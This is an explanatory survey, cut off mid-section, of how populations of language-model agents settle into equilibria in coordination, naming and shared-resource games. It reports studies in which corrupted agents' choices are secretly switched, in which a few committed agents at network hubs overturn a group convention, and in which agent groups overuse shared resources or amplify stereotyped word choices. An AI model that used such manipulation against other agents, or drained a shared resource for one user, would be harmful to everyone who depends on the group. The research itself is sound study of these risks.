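# Which equilibria groups of language-model agents reach, and how rules change them

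## What does it mean for a population of AI agents to reach an equilibrium?

A language-model agent is a language model with a role, a goal, a record of past events and a set of actions to choose from. When several agents draw on a shared resource, pay into one fund or must agree on a choice, what each one gets depends on what the others do. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, and researchers use its central idea, equilibrium, to describe the behaviour a group of agents settles into. An equilibrium is, roughly, a combination of behaviours in which no agent has a reason to change its own behaviour if the others keep theirs.

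*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which many AI assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to an online service that limits how fast it answers. Each assistant can send as many requests as would help its user, or hold back to keep the service available. If too many send heavily, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants do not know one another and have no way to agree on a norm, and they decide too fast for users to approve each decision. Whether they settle into a fast service or a clogged one depends on how much they gain from restraint and from heavy use. Two small games illustrate this.

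### One equilibrium: the prisoner's dilemma

A smaller version of the case has only two assistants, A and B. Each either holds back (cooperates) or sends heavily (defects). A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player, where higher is better. With the payoffs that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses to test language-model agents, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

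| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. In both cases, defecting is A's best response, the choice with the highest payoff given what the other player does. Cooperating is therefore a dominated action, meaning that another action has a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

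A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this table. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either player could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

In a game with a single move, a strategy is an action or a probability for each action. In a longer game, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry defines a strategy as an instruction for every point at which the player might have to choose, including points the game never reaches. A Nash equilibrium can therefore depend on a threat that would hurt the player who carried it out. Suppose A moves first and B watches. If A holds back, both get 2. If A sends heavily, B can tolerate it, which gives A 3 and B 1, or flood the service, which gives both 0. If B's strategy is to flood if A sends heavily,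 A does best to hold back. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium because B never has to carry out the threat. But if A did send heavily, flooding would give B 0 instead of 1.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out empty threats of this kind. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every decision point onward, whether or not play reaches that point. In the example, only heavy use by A and acceptance by B meet this requirement. The stricter test matters wherever agents cooperate because they fear later punishment. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, it implies that both players defect in every round. They defect in the last round because nobody can punish them afterward. Since they will defect then whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier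 round.

### Two equilibria: the stag hunt

Raising the payoff of mutual cooperation from 2 to 4 and that of mutual defection from 1 to 2, without changing the other payoffs, turns the game into a stag hunt. The name comes from a story in Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
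| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

For the assistants, this is a service that runs so well under restraint that nobody gains from heavy use as long as the other holds back. Two stag hunters have no reason to change, since switching takes a player from 4 to 3. Two hare hunters have no reason to change either, since switching takes a player from 2 to 0. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. (There is a third, fragile one in which each player randomises.)

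A's better action depends on what A believes about B. If A believes B will hunt stag with probability *q*, stag is worth 4*q* to A and hare is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. Stag is worth more only when *q* is above 2/3, so an agent that thinks its partner is only somewhat more likely than not to hunt stag should still hunt hare.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), named two criteria that favor different equilibria in this game. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, because every player gets more in it than in the other, while the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. For two players with two actions, the test for risk dominance multiplies together what each player would lose by switching while the other stays, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Each player would lose 1 by switching from stag,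 for a product of 1, and 2 by switching from hare, for a product of 4. In a symmetric game like this one, the test is equivalent to finding the action with the higher average payoff against a partner who chooses by tossing a coin, which is 2.5 for hare and 2 for stag.

Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, but Harsanyi reversed the ranking in 1995. One argument for the stag, from the economist Thomas Schelling, is that players know they would talk each other into the better equilibrium if they could talk, so they can reach it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson object in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993) that this nearly assumes the collective rationality it is meant to explain. In their example, you are offered a bet that wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. The better equilibrium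 is for both to accept, but accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90% sure the stranger will too, and many people would hesitate even after a conversation. Human subjects in laboratories often miss the better equilibrium, and they do not reliably follow risk dominance either. In the coordination game of *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, one equilibrium was both payoff dominant and risk dominant, but only half the subjects chose the action that leads to it.

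Larger groups can make the good outcome much harder to reach. In one version of the stag hunt, hunting stag pays 1 if everybody joins and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always pays 2/3. If each of the others joins independently with probability *t*, hunting stag in a group of *n* has an expected payoff of *t* to the power *n* − 1. Stag is then the better choice only if *t* exceeds 2/3 with two players, 0.92 with six, and 0.996 with a hundred. The theory is also less settled for larger groups, because van Damme and Carlsson show that several definitions of riskiness that agree for two players generally give different answers for three or more.

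Another line of theory predicts which equilibrium a population reaches from how its agents learn. In some classic models, agents keep making small random errors, and these lead the population to the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run. In the model in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026), sufficiently risk-seeking agents reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while sufficiently risk-averse agents reach the one whose action has the better worst case, which is hare in the table above. These results are useful for comparison but cannot replace experiments with language models. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a study of language-model agents in stag hunts, points out that the theories do not establish that language models form and revise beliefs as the theories assume.

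Sometimes payoffs give agents no reason to choose one equilibrium over another. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. All 100 matches are equilibria with the same payoff, and two agents choosing at random would match 1% of the time. People do far better because many of them pick 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called such choices focal points, meaning options that stand out for reasons other than their payoffs. A focal point helps only if the same option stands out to everyone. Aharon and colleagues read the reasoning of one model, GPT-oss-120B, and found that long deliberations often ended in an arbitrary rule, such as picking the first option on the list. That rule works only if both agents see the list in the same order.

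### From a payoff table to a prompt

To have a language model play a game, researchers describe the game in a written prompt. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma this way. Each prompt gave the payoffs of two options under neutral labels such as J and F, listed the choices made in every earlier round, and asked for the next choice. The model replied in text, and a program extracted the move. Tewolde and colleagues also instructed each agent to maximise its own points, and let it answer with probabilities, from which the program drew an action. Willis and colleagues instead had a model write a strategy once, then ran it as code.

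A payoff is supposed to reflect everything a player cares about, so the points in a prompt are payoffs in the full sense only if the agent acts to get more of them. If both agents in the prisoner's dilemma valued the other's points as much as their own, mutual cooperation would be worth 4 to each, one cooperating and the other defecting would be worth 3, and mutual defection would be worth 2. Each agent's best response would then be to cooperate, whatever the other did. An observer who looked only at the printed table would conclude that both had chosen a dominated action. Stating a goal in the prompt narrows the gap between points and payoffs, although a model may not follow it.

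### Three questions to keep apart

Studies of agent groups often conflate three questions: which equilibria exist, which one the group reaches, and whether the group's play is an equilibrium at all.

The equilibria of a game can be calculated from its rules, without running a language model. Changing the rules can change which equilibria exist. For instance, Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts with binding payments can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium outcome of the prisoner's dilemma, although it remains an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect.

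Calculation can narrow the possible outcomes of a stag hunt to a few equilibria, but finding out which one a group reaches takes an experiment. The result may depend on the model, the wording of the prompt or what happened in the first few rounds, none of which appears in the payoff table.

A group may also fail to play any equilibrium. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each and let them pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120, there was a probability *p* that a catastrophe would destroy everything the players had kept. They show that when *p* is below 1 and players don't randomise, the players' total payments can form an equilibrium in only two cases. Either nobody pays anything, or the pool ends at exactly 120 and nobody has paid more than *p* times 40. This is because anyone who pays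 into a pool that falls short would do better to pay nothing, and if the pool exceeds 120, somebody could pay 2 less and still be safe.

Six copies of the model Grok 4.20 reached the target in every game but kept paying until each had about 5 units left. Six copies of Qwen3-235B typically paid 2 units a round until the last round, when almost all of them paid nothing, and they missed the target in 98% of games. Neither pattern fits an equilibrium. Over a range of risks above one half, both groups earned less in most games than they would have in the worst equilibrium, where nobody pays. Concern for the other players wouldn't make Grok 4.20's play an equilibrium either, because payments into a pool that has already reached its target help nobody.

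### Three meanings of "population"

The word "population" covers different kinds of groups in these experiments. In self-play, copies of the same model fill every position in the game. This is convenient, but copies share their habits. Aharon and colleagues found that models from one family coordinate substantially better because their answers vary less, so success among copies may be weak evidence about agents from different companies. Self-play results also don't show how a model chooses, because copies that weigh the stakes and copies that follow a fixed rule can play identically.

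A mixed population puts different models, or agents with different instructions, into the same game. The outcome can be far from what any of the models does when it plays only with copies of itself. In the pool game, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one copy with Qwen3-235B, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

The third kind of population is a pool of users who change their agents over time. Willis and colleagues simulate 512 users, each with a model and a general instruction to be selfish or to favour the group. After a set of games, a user compares results with a randomly chosen peer and may copy the peer's setup. The probability of copying rises with the difference in payoff. Under this process, called payoff-biased imitation, an equilibrium is a mixture of agents that copying moves the pool toward and where the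 pool tends to stay.

Such a mixture need not be a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game, because imitation favours whoever earns more than the others, even when everyone is worse off. For example, in the pool game with *p* at 0.9, if all six players pay 20, the pool reaches exactly 120 and each player keeps 20. If one player pays 18 instead, the pool misses its target and that player's expected payoff falls from 20 to 2.2, while the other five players' payoffs fall to 2.0. A player choosing a best response would not make this change, but a user looking for the most successful agent in the group would copy the one that did.

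## Which outcome do agents settle on when everyone gains from agreeing?

In the naming game, two agents from a population meet at random at each step, and each picks a word from a list. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ. Each agent remembers its last few meetings, and its score doesn't depend on whether the whole population agrees. Everyone using the same word is a Nash equilibrium, whichever word it is. Every match gives the same payoff, as in the game of picking a number from 1 to 100, so payoffs cannot explain which word a group settles on.

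### How a shared word emerges

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), groups of 24 agents played this game with a list of ten letters and a memory of five meetings. Each group consisted of copies of one model: Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompt described a game between two players, without mentioning a larger population, and asked the model to predict what one of them would choose next.

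With all four models, groups moved from frequent mismatches to a single shared letter. Three of the models got there within 15 rounds, while Llama-2-70b-Chat took longer. A round is enough meetings to give the average agent at least one. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 letters. Critics have objected that this behaviour is indistinguishable from recall of training data, which the team disputes in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025).

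Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. The order of the list cannot explain this, because the team shuffled it for every agent at every meeting. Individual preference explains part of it. When agents with no memory were given the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A, and their groups settled on A. But when the list held ten letters without A, the first choices of Llama-2-70b-Chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no significant preference, and their groups still favoured certain letters. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias.

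A test that detects no preference in first choices could have missed a small one. Stronger evidence comes from a version with only two letters, Q and M, in which Ashery and colleagues traced how the bias arose. After one meeting, agents treated the letters alike, almost always keeping their letter if it had matched and switching if it had not. The difference appeared at the third meeting. For example, an agent might have failed twice, once by saying M to a partner who said Q and once by saying Q to a partner who said M. With these failures in one order, the agent chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout the same history, it chose Q only 45% of the time. The two figures would have been the same if the agent had treated the letters as interchangeable. The model's preference was therefore in how it responded to a mixed record, which no test of its first choice could reveal.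 Once these responses put one letter slightly ahead, more agents matched with it and kept using it.

### From one model's habits to a population's choice

Running thousands of live models is slow and expensive, so *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) measured each model's behaviour once and then simulated it. The study used two words at a time. An agent and its partner each choose one, so a meeting has four possible outcomes, and an agent that remembers up to five meetings can be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 memory states. For each state, the researchers described the memory in a prompt and recorded the probability that the model gave each word as its answer.

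The resulting table lists the probability that an agent will choose each word, for every memory state the game can produce. A simulated agent looks up its memory state, picks a word according to the listed probabilities, adds the meeting to its memory and drops the oldest one if the memory is full. These simulations closely matched groups of live models.

Flint and colleagues built tables for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, using eleven pairs of words from a benchmark of social stereotypes. They then ran 1,000 simulated games with 24 agents for each model and pair. Interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

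- **Amplification.** Given "American" and "Mexican", agents already leaned toward "Mexican", and groups settled on it more often than that lean would suggest.
- **Creation.** Given "White" and "African", agents started out neutral, but groups favoured "African".
- **Reversal.** Given "straight" and "gay", agents leaned toward "straight", but groups usually settled on "gay".

These three examples held for both Llama and GPT-4o. For other pairs, the outcome depended on the model. Agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of QwQ and Phi converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama on "his". Testing a single agent with an empty memory would not have predicted which word each model's groups would choose.

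### Why larger groups become predictable

Group size also affects which word agents settle on. For GPT-4o with "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest population shown to 72%, 98% and finally 100% as the population grew. For every model and word pair that reached agreement, Flint and colleagues found a size beyond which every run ended on the same word. That size was 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". Size can also determine whether a preference reverses, as Llama switched from "straight" to "gay" only in groups of six or more.

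Chance explains much of the difference between small and large groups. If neutral agents each choose between two words, the share choosing the first will typically differ from one half by about 10 percentage points in a group of 24, but by only half a point in a group of 10,000. In a small group, this early imbalance can lead agents to settle on either word before the model's systematic bias in responding to mixed histories has much effect. In a large group, the random choices average out and that bias determines the outcome.

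To describe the limit of a very large population, Flint and colleagues used a mean-field equation, which tracks the fraction of agents in each memory state instead of following individual agents:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *x*ₖ is the fraction of agents in memory state *k*. The product *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ is the chance that an agent in state *i* meets one in state *j*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the chance that the first agent leaves that meeting in state *k*. The double sum is the flow of agents into state *k*, and −*x*ₖ is the flow out, since every meeting updates an agent's memory.

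A fixed point is a mixture of memories at which the two flows balance for every state, so the mixture stops changing. Consensus on either word is a fixed point if agents who remember five matches on that word keep repeating it. If that fixed point is stable, a few dissenters will return to the agreed word, but if it is unstable, their dissent will spread.

For most models and pairs, either both consensuses were stable or only the one on the favoured word was. When both are stable, the outcome depends on where the population starts. The starting points that lead to a given consensus form its basin of attraction. All these populations start with empty memories, and a large population follows the equation almost exactly, so it ends in the same basin every time, even though the other consensus is also stable. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that such a regularity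 is not a norm, because a norm requires that similar communities be able to settle on different outcomes. By this definition, the same game with the same agents can produce a norm in a small population and not in a large one.

A few large populations never agreed. When Llama agents chose between "less" and "more", both consensus points were unstable, and the population stayed mixed. Agreement on either word is still a Nash equilibrium, but Llama agents did not reliably choose the best response to it, so the game's equilibria did not match the population's stable states.

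### Who meets whom, and how much they remember

In all of these simulations, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) instead gave the same simulated agents fixed sets of neighbours, in populations of 1,000 to 100,000. Some networks had hubs, meaning agents with many more neighbours than most. In the sparsest, every agent had exactly four neighbours.

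For three of the four models, agents took longer to agree on sparser networks, up to twelve times as long. Sparser networks seldom changed which word won. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 favoured the same word on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, populations of 10,000 choosing between "she" and "he" always settled on "she" when any two agents could meet, but settled on "he" in 95% of runs when each agent had four neighbours. This reversal grew stronger in larger populations, so early luck did not cause it.

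A network can also produce agreement where free mixing does not. Large Llama populations never agreed on "young" or "old" when everyone could meet, but always did on the network where each agent had four neighbours. Agreement disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every meeting, so it depended on repeated contact with the same partners. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, human groups reached a common convention when they mixed freely but not on a random network with four neighbours each.

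Neighbours can agree with each other while the group as a whole remains divided. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran 432 naming games with 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents chose from ten letters and could remember 2, 5 or 10 meetings. Each agent had three neighbours. Some networks were well mixed, while others had clusters joined by a few agents.

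| | Matches at the end, memory of 2 | Matches at the end, memory of 10 | Meetings before settling, memory of 2 | Meetings before settling, memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Well-mixed networks** | 99.6% | 85.2% | 419 | 615 |
| **Clustered networks** | 94.2% | 89.1% | 926 | 190 |

With long memories, clustered groups settled about three times as fast as well-mixed ones, though settling here means only that the number of competing letters had stopped changing. Clustered groups kept more letters in use because different clusters had fixed on different ones. Agents that linked clusters matched their partners less often because they kept meeting users of other letters, and a longer memory retained more of those conflicting meetings. An evaluator who counted only successful matches would miss most of this division.

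Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that fictitious play predicted an agent's next letter better than a rule based on which letters had earned the agent most. In fictitious play, an agent expects partners to choose as they recently have and picks the best reply. Given 240 of the same histories, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini chose the same letter as Gemini 95% and 94% of the time, respectively. This suggests that fictitious play is not unique to Gemini. It does not show that groups of the three models would reach the same outcome, since small differences in reading a history can compound into opposite outcomes, as Flint and colleagues' results show.

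Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, can also affect how quickly agents agree. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied a variant of the game in which one agent proposes a word and the other agent's model answers yes or no. With 150 agents, higher temperature slowed agreement among copies of Llama 3.1 8B, made little difference for Mistral 7B, and sped up agreement among copies of Phi-3 14B. At the lowest temperature, Phi-3 agents rejected so many proposals, including words they already knew, that they accumulated long lists of words, and about seven words were still in competition after 90,000 meetings.

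### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Once a population has agreed on a word, a few committed agents that always use a different one can sometimes convert everyone else. Ashery and colleagues tested this by adding such agents to a group whose members remembered only matches on the established word. The whole group switched when the share of committed agents exceeded a critical level, and otherwise mostly kept the old word. Overturning a word that the group would have favoured anyway took more committed agents than overturning its rival. Passaro and colleagues report that the critical share ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model, compared with about 25% in a similar experiment with people.

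Passaro and colleagues measured critical shares in populations of 10,000. The table gives the median critical share across word pairs when they placed the committed agents at random.

| | Favoured word, anyone can meet | Favoured word, four neighbours each | Other word, anyone can meet | Other word, four neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| **Phi-4** | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
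| **QwQ-32B** | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

A test in which any agent can meet any other would overstate how well a convention holds up on a sparse network for GPT-4o and Phi-4, and understate it for Llama's favoured words. The committed agents' position mattered more than the network's sparseness. On the network with the most pronounced hubs, the median critical share was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions. An attacker who controlled the hubs would need only agents that persistently chose one word, without false messages or hidden instructions.

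Some conventions collapsed even without committed agents attacking them. Llama populations that started in full agreement on "short" abandoned it on every network. The critical share of committed agents in such a case is zero because the convention was never stable, so it does not measure the strength of an attack.

Hubs also had a large effect in a game where interests conflict. In *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025), 50 copies of a small Llama model, each with a personality described in its prompt, played prisoner's dilemmas with their neighbours. Changing only the hubs' personalities raised cooperation from 28% to 67%. Because the personalities were assigned, the result is stronger evidence about the influence of a central position than about how models behave without an assigned personality.

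### Agreeing without a history

Agents in the naming game can learn from past meetings, but agents that have only one chance to agree and cannot talk need a focal point. Aharon and colleagues tested this with 28 multiple-choice questions that about 50 people had answered in experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The instructions came in three forms: pick any answer, guess what a randomly paired participant would pick, or try to choose the same answer as a partner. The main comparison covered seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

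The researchers scored agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen respondents gave the same answer, times the number of options. Random answers score 1 on average. With four options, complete agreement would score 4.

When told simply to pick, the models agreed with one another more than people did. Their lead narrowed when the instruction was to coordinate. They remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham ones. On those, the models tended to choose central options, while people drew on a wider range of cues. The models' lead was largest when nobody asked them to coordinate, which suggests that they matched because they had similar habits rather than because they worked out what a partner would choose.

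More reasoning did not help GPT-oss, and in some cases made its agreement worse. Asking the models for the option that would stand out most to people did not help much either. Asking for the most culturally relevant option raised the models to human level or above on both sets of questions. This is a simple remedy for agents from different companies, but it works only if all of them receive the instruction and the options differ in cultural significance.

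Some coordination games have equilibria that favour different players. In the Bargaining Table, two players see disks on a board, and each assigns every disk to one player or the other. If they agree on a disk, the player they named gets its value; otherwise, both lose a fifth of that value. Every complete agreement is a Nash equilibrium, including those that give one player everything. Paired with recorded human choices, GPT-oss-20B earned 28.5 on average and its human partners earned 18.8. The larger GPT-oss-120B also earned 28.5, but its partners earned 32.0. When the researchers asked the smaller model to look for the most salient assignment, its partners' average rose to 26.4 and its own fell to 24.3. The partners' earnings varied more across these cases than the models' own, so measuring only the models' earnings would miss most of the difference.

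### When the better outcome is riskier

The available experiments with stag hunts give some evidence that language-model agents reach the better, payoff-dominant outcome. They do not show that agents generally prefer it to the safer, risk-dominant one, because the two outcomes rarely differed unless agents were also told which one to seek.

The most direct test is *Be Careful Who You Trust*, which had two, three or five copies of one model play a stag hunt for up to four rounds. Stag paid 4 if enough agents chose it and 0 otherwise, while hare always paid 2. Agents moved in turn and saw the announced choices of those before them. The seven models tested included GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B. In groups where all announcements were accurate, average payoffs came close to the maximum of 4.

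Those groups had only two agents. With these payoffs, the two-player game has no risk-dominant equilibrium, because an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to choose stag or hare expects 2 from either action. The setting that the researchers studied most closely had five agents, and at least three had to choose stag for it to succeed. If each of the other four chooses stag with probability 1/2, at least two of them will do so with probability 11/16, which makes stag worth 2.75 on average, against 2 for hare. Stag is the better choice whenever each of the others chooses it with probability above about 0.39. If all five had been needed, that threshold would have been 0.84. Both criteria therefore predict high rates of stag in this setting, and the prompt also told agents to help the group reach the best equilibrium.

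The experiment gives clearer evidence about unreliable messages. The researchers designated some agents as corrupted and had a program switch their choices from stag to hare or from hare to stag. The switched choice counted toward the result and appeared in the public record with a newly written justification. The other agents did not know this could happen.

With one corrupted agent in five, enough agents chose stag to succeed in 97% of rounds. With four in five, the agents' original choices would have succeeded in 78% of rounds, but only 12% succeeded after the program reversed the corrupted agents' choices. The reversals themselves caused most of this drop, since if all five agents choose stag and the program reverses four of them, only one stag remains. The agents also chose stag less often as corruption increased, but this decline was far less sharp than the fall in success.

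Uncorrupted agents lowered their payoffs by persisting with stag. In the five-agent groups, they averaged 1.70 per turn with three corrupted agents and 1.44 with four, while each could have had 2 by always choosing hare. Because the program changed both what agents saw and what counted, the experiment cannot show how much damage false messages alone would do.

Agents were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all earlier announcements were for stag than when none were. A simple rule, which uses the announcements to estimate how likely others are to choose stag and then picks the action with the higher expected payoff, matched 83% of choices. Several models matched versions of the rule 86% to 96% of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B matched only about 62% and showed no clear switch from hare to stag. These are correlations, and an agent that merely copied the majority would often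 fit the rule too.

In a broader comparison, Affonso tested 25 models on six coordination games, including two stag hunts and a focal-point game. The models' average coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%, a much narrower range than for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But these averages include matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. They also count two agents who both hunt hare as coordinated, so models with similar averages could settle on opposite equilibria.

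If agents respond to others' recent moves, as they appeared to in the naming game and the stag hunt, a group's first moves may matter more than either criterion. With the payoffs used to introduce the stag hunt, stag is the better choice only when more than two thirds of partners choose it. A large, freely mixing population in which 60% open with stag should then drift to hare, and one in which 75% do so should drift to stag. Testing that prediction would require large groups, instructions that do not recommend an outcome, and payoffs that make hare the safer choice.

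## Do agents keep cooperating when taking more pays?

Agents who share a convention all gain by keeping to it, but agents who share a fishery, a computing budget or an energy store can each gain, at least for a while, by taking more than the others. Economists call these common-pool resources, meaning that many users can draw on them, it is hard to keep anyone out, and whatever one user takes is no longer there for the rest. If the resource regrows, heavy use today also reduces how much everyone can take later.

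### A lake with five fishers

Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they decide at the same time how much to catch, and the fish that remain then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 remain each time and the lake refills, so each catches 120 tons over a year. If each tries to catch 12 tons a month instead, 40 remain after the first month and grow to 80. After the second month, 20 remain and grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to catch 60 tons, but only 40 are left, so they empty the lake and each ends up with 32 tons in total.

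Suppose the lake is full and one agent catches 15 tons while the other four catch 10 each. The remaining 45 tons grow to 90. To refill the lake, the agents must leave 50 tons the next month, so they can catch only 40, or 8 each. Over the two months, the overfisher catches 23 tons instead of 20, and each of the others catches 18. The overfisher gains 3 tons, while the group as a whole loses 5. This makes the lake a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by taking more but all lose if everyone does. If the others respond by taking more themselves, however, the overfisher may lose far more than 3 tons over the year.

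### GovSim and its replications

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the lake as part of GovSim, a simulation that tests whether language-model agents can manage a shared resource. Its two other settings, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic. Five copies of one model choose their catches privately, then see what everyone caught and discuss it freely. A run lasts up to 12 months and ends early if the stock falls below 5 tons.

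Most of the 15 models exhausted the resource, many of them in the first month. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it for all 12 months in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Discussion helped the more successful models, whose overuse rose by 22% when the researchers removed it. But the agents made their first catch before their first discussion, so discussion couldn't help groups that emptied the lake with that catch.

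Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures more to poor foresight than to greed. In one test, they added a sentence to each agent's memory that gave the current sustainable limit and warned that the stock would shrink if everyone exceeded it. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. The researchers call this universalization, after the moral test that asks what would happen if everybody did the same. The sentence also gives the agent a number it would otherwise have to work out, so the improvement may come more from having that number than from moral reasoning. *Theory of Scene* (2026) omits the sentence from a later version of the game for a similar reason, treating it as reasoning handed to the agent from outside.

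Two replications from 2025 largely confirmed the original results and also tested newer models. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) ran the fishery a few times per model, with and without the added sentence.

| | Months survived, original prompt | Tons per agent, original prompt | Months survived, added sentence | Tons per agent, added sentence |
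|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 12 | 119 | 12 | 120 |
| **GPT-4o** | 12 | 71 | 12 | 116 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 1 | 20 | 12 | 120 |
| **Llama-3-70B** | 2 | 23 | 12 | 74 |

A small change took GPT-4o-mini from immediate collapse to a perfect score. It also did well when Curvo and colleagues presented the same mathematical problem as household trash that the agents had to remove. In a group with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, one GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month but cut its catch after the others objected, and the lake survived. With two GPT-4o-mini agents in the group, the lake survived in one of three runs, and with three GPT-4o-mini agents it collapsed after a month.

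The other replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025), found that models trained for reasoning, such as Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1, outperformed general-purpose models of similar size. It also found that an explicit limit helped older models more than newer ones. Other researchers have since changed the game. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), for example, agents can write their own fishing laws.

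Groups can preserve a resource and still underuse it. GPT-4o's groups kept the lake alive under the original prompt but caught only 71 of a possible 120 tons each. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) examines underuse in groups of nine agents with up to eight jobs to complete. Groups of a model called Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. When the researchers added a different number to each agent's prompt, the average rose to 7.25, but when all nine agents received the same number, it fell to 5.1. The overall share of requests for one option, A, hardly differed between these two versions, but the way those requests were distributed within each group did, which suggests that agents with identical information tend to err together.

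### A reserve that agents drain although they need it later

GovSim measures whether a resource lasts, but a collapse alone does not show whether self-interested users could have avoided it. To address this, *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with computed strategies for the same game.

Four copies of one model each manage electricity for a user who also produces some. By day, each agent has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which it can store in its own battery or add to a shared reserve. At night it needs 10 kWh, which it can reduce by up to 3 kWh by switching things off. It can request whatever its battery does not cover from the reserve, and it buys any remaining shortfall from the grid at high cost. If all four agents keep their whole surplus and switch nothing off, each is 2.75 kWh short every night, and together they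 need 11 kWh from the reserve.

The reserve also refills from a renewable source. Each day it gains *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*), where *S* is the energy it holds, *K* is its capacity and *r* is its regrowth rate. Regrowth peaks at *rK*/4 a day, when the reserve is half full. The reserve starts at 30 kWh and can hold 60. The researchers changed only *r*, setting peak regrowth at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a day, so the agents' need was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the peak.

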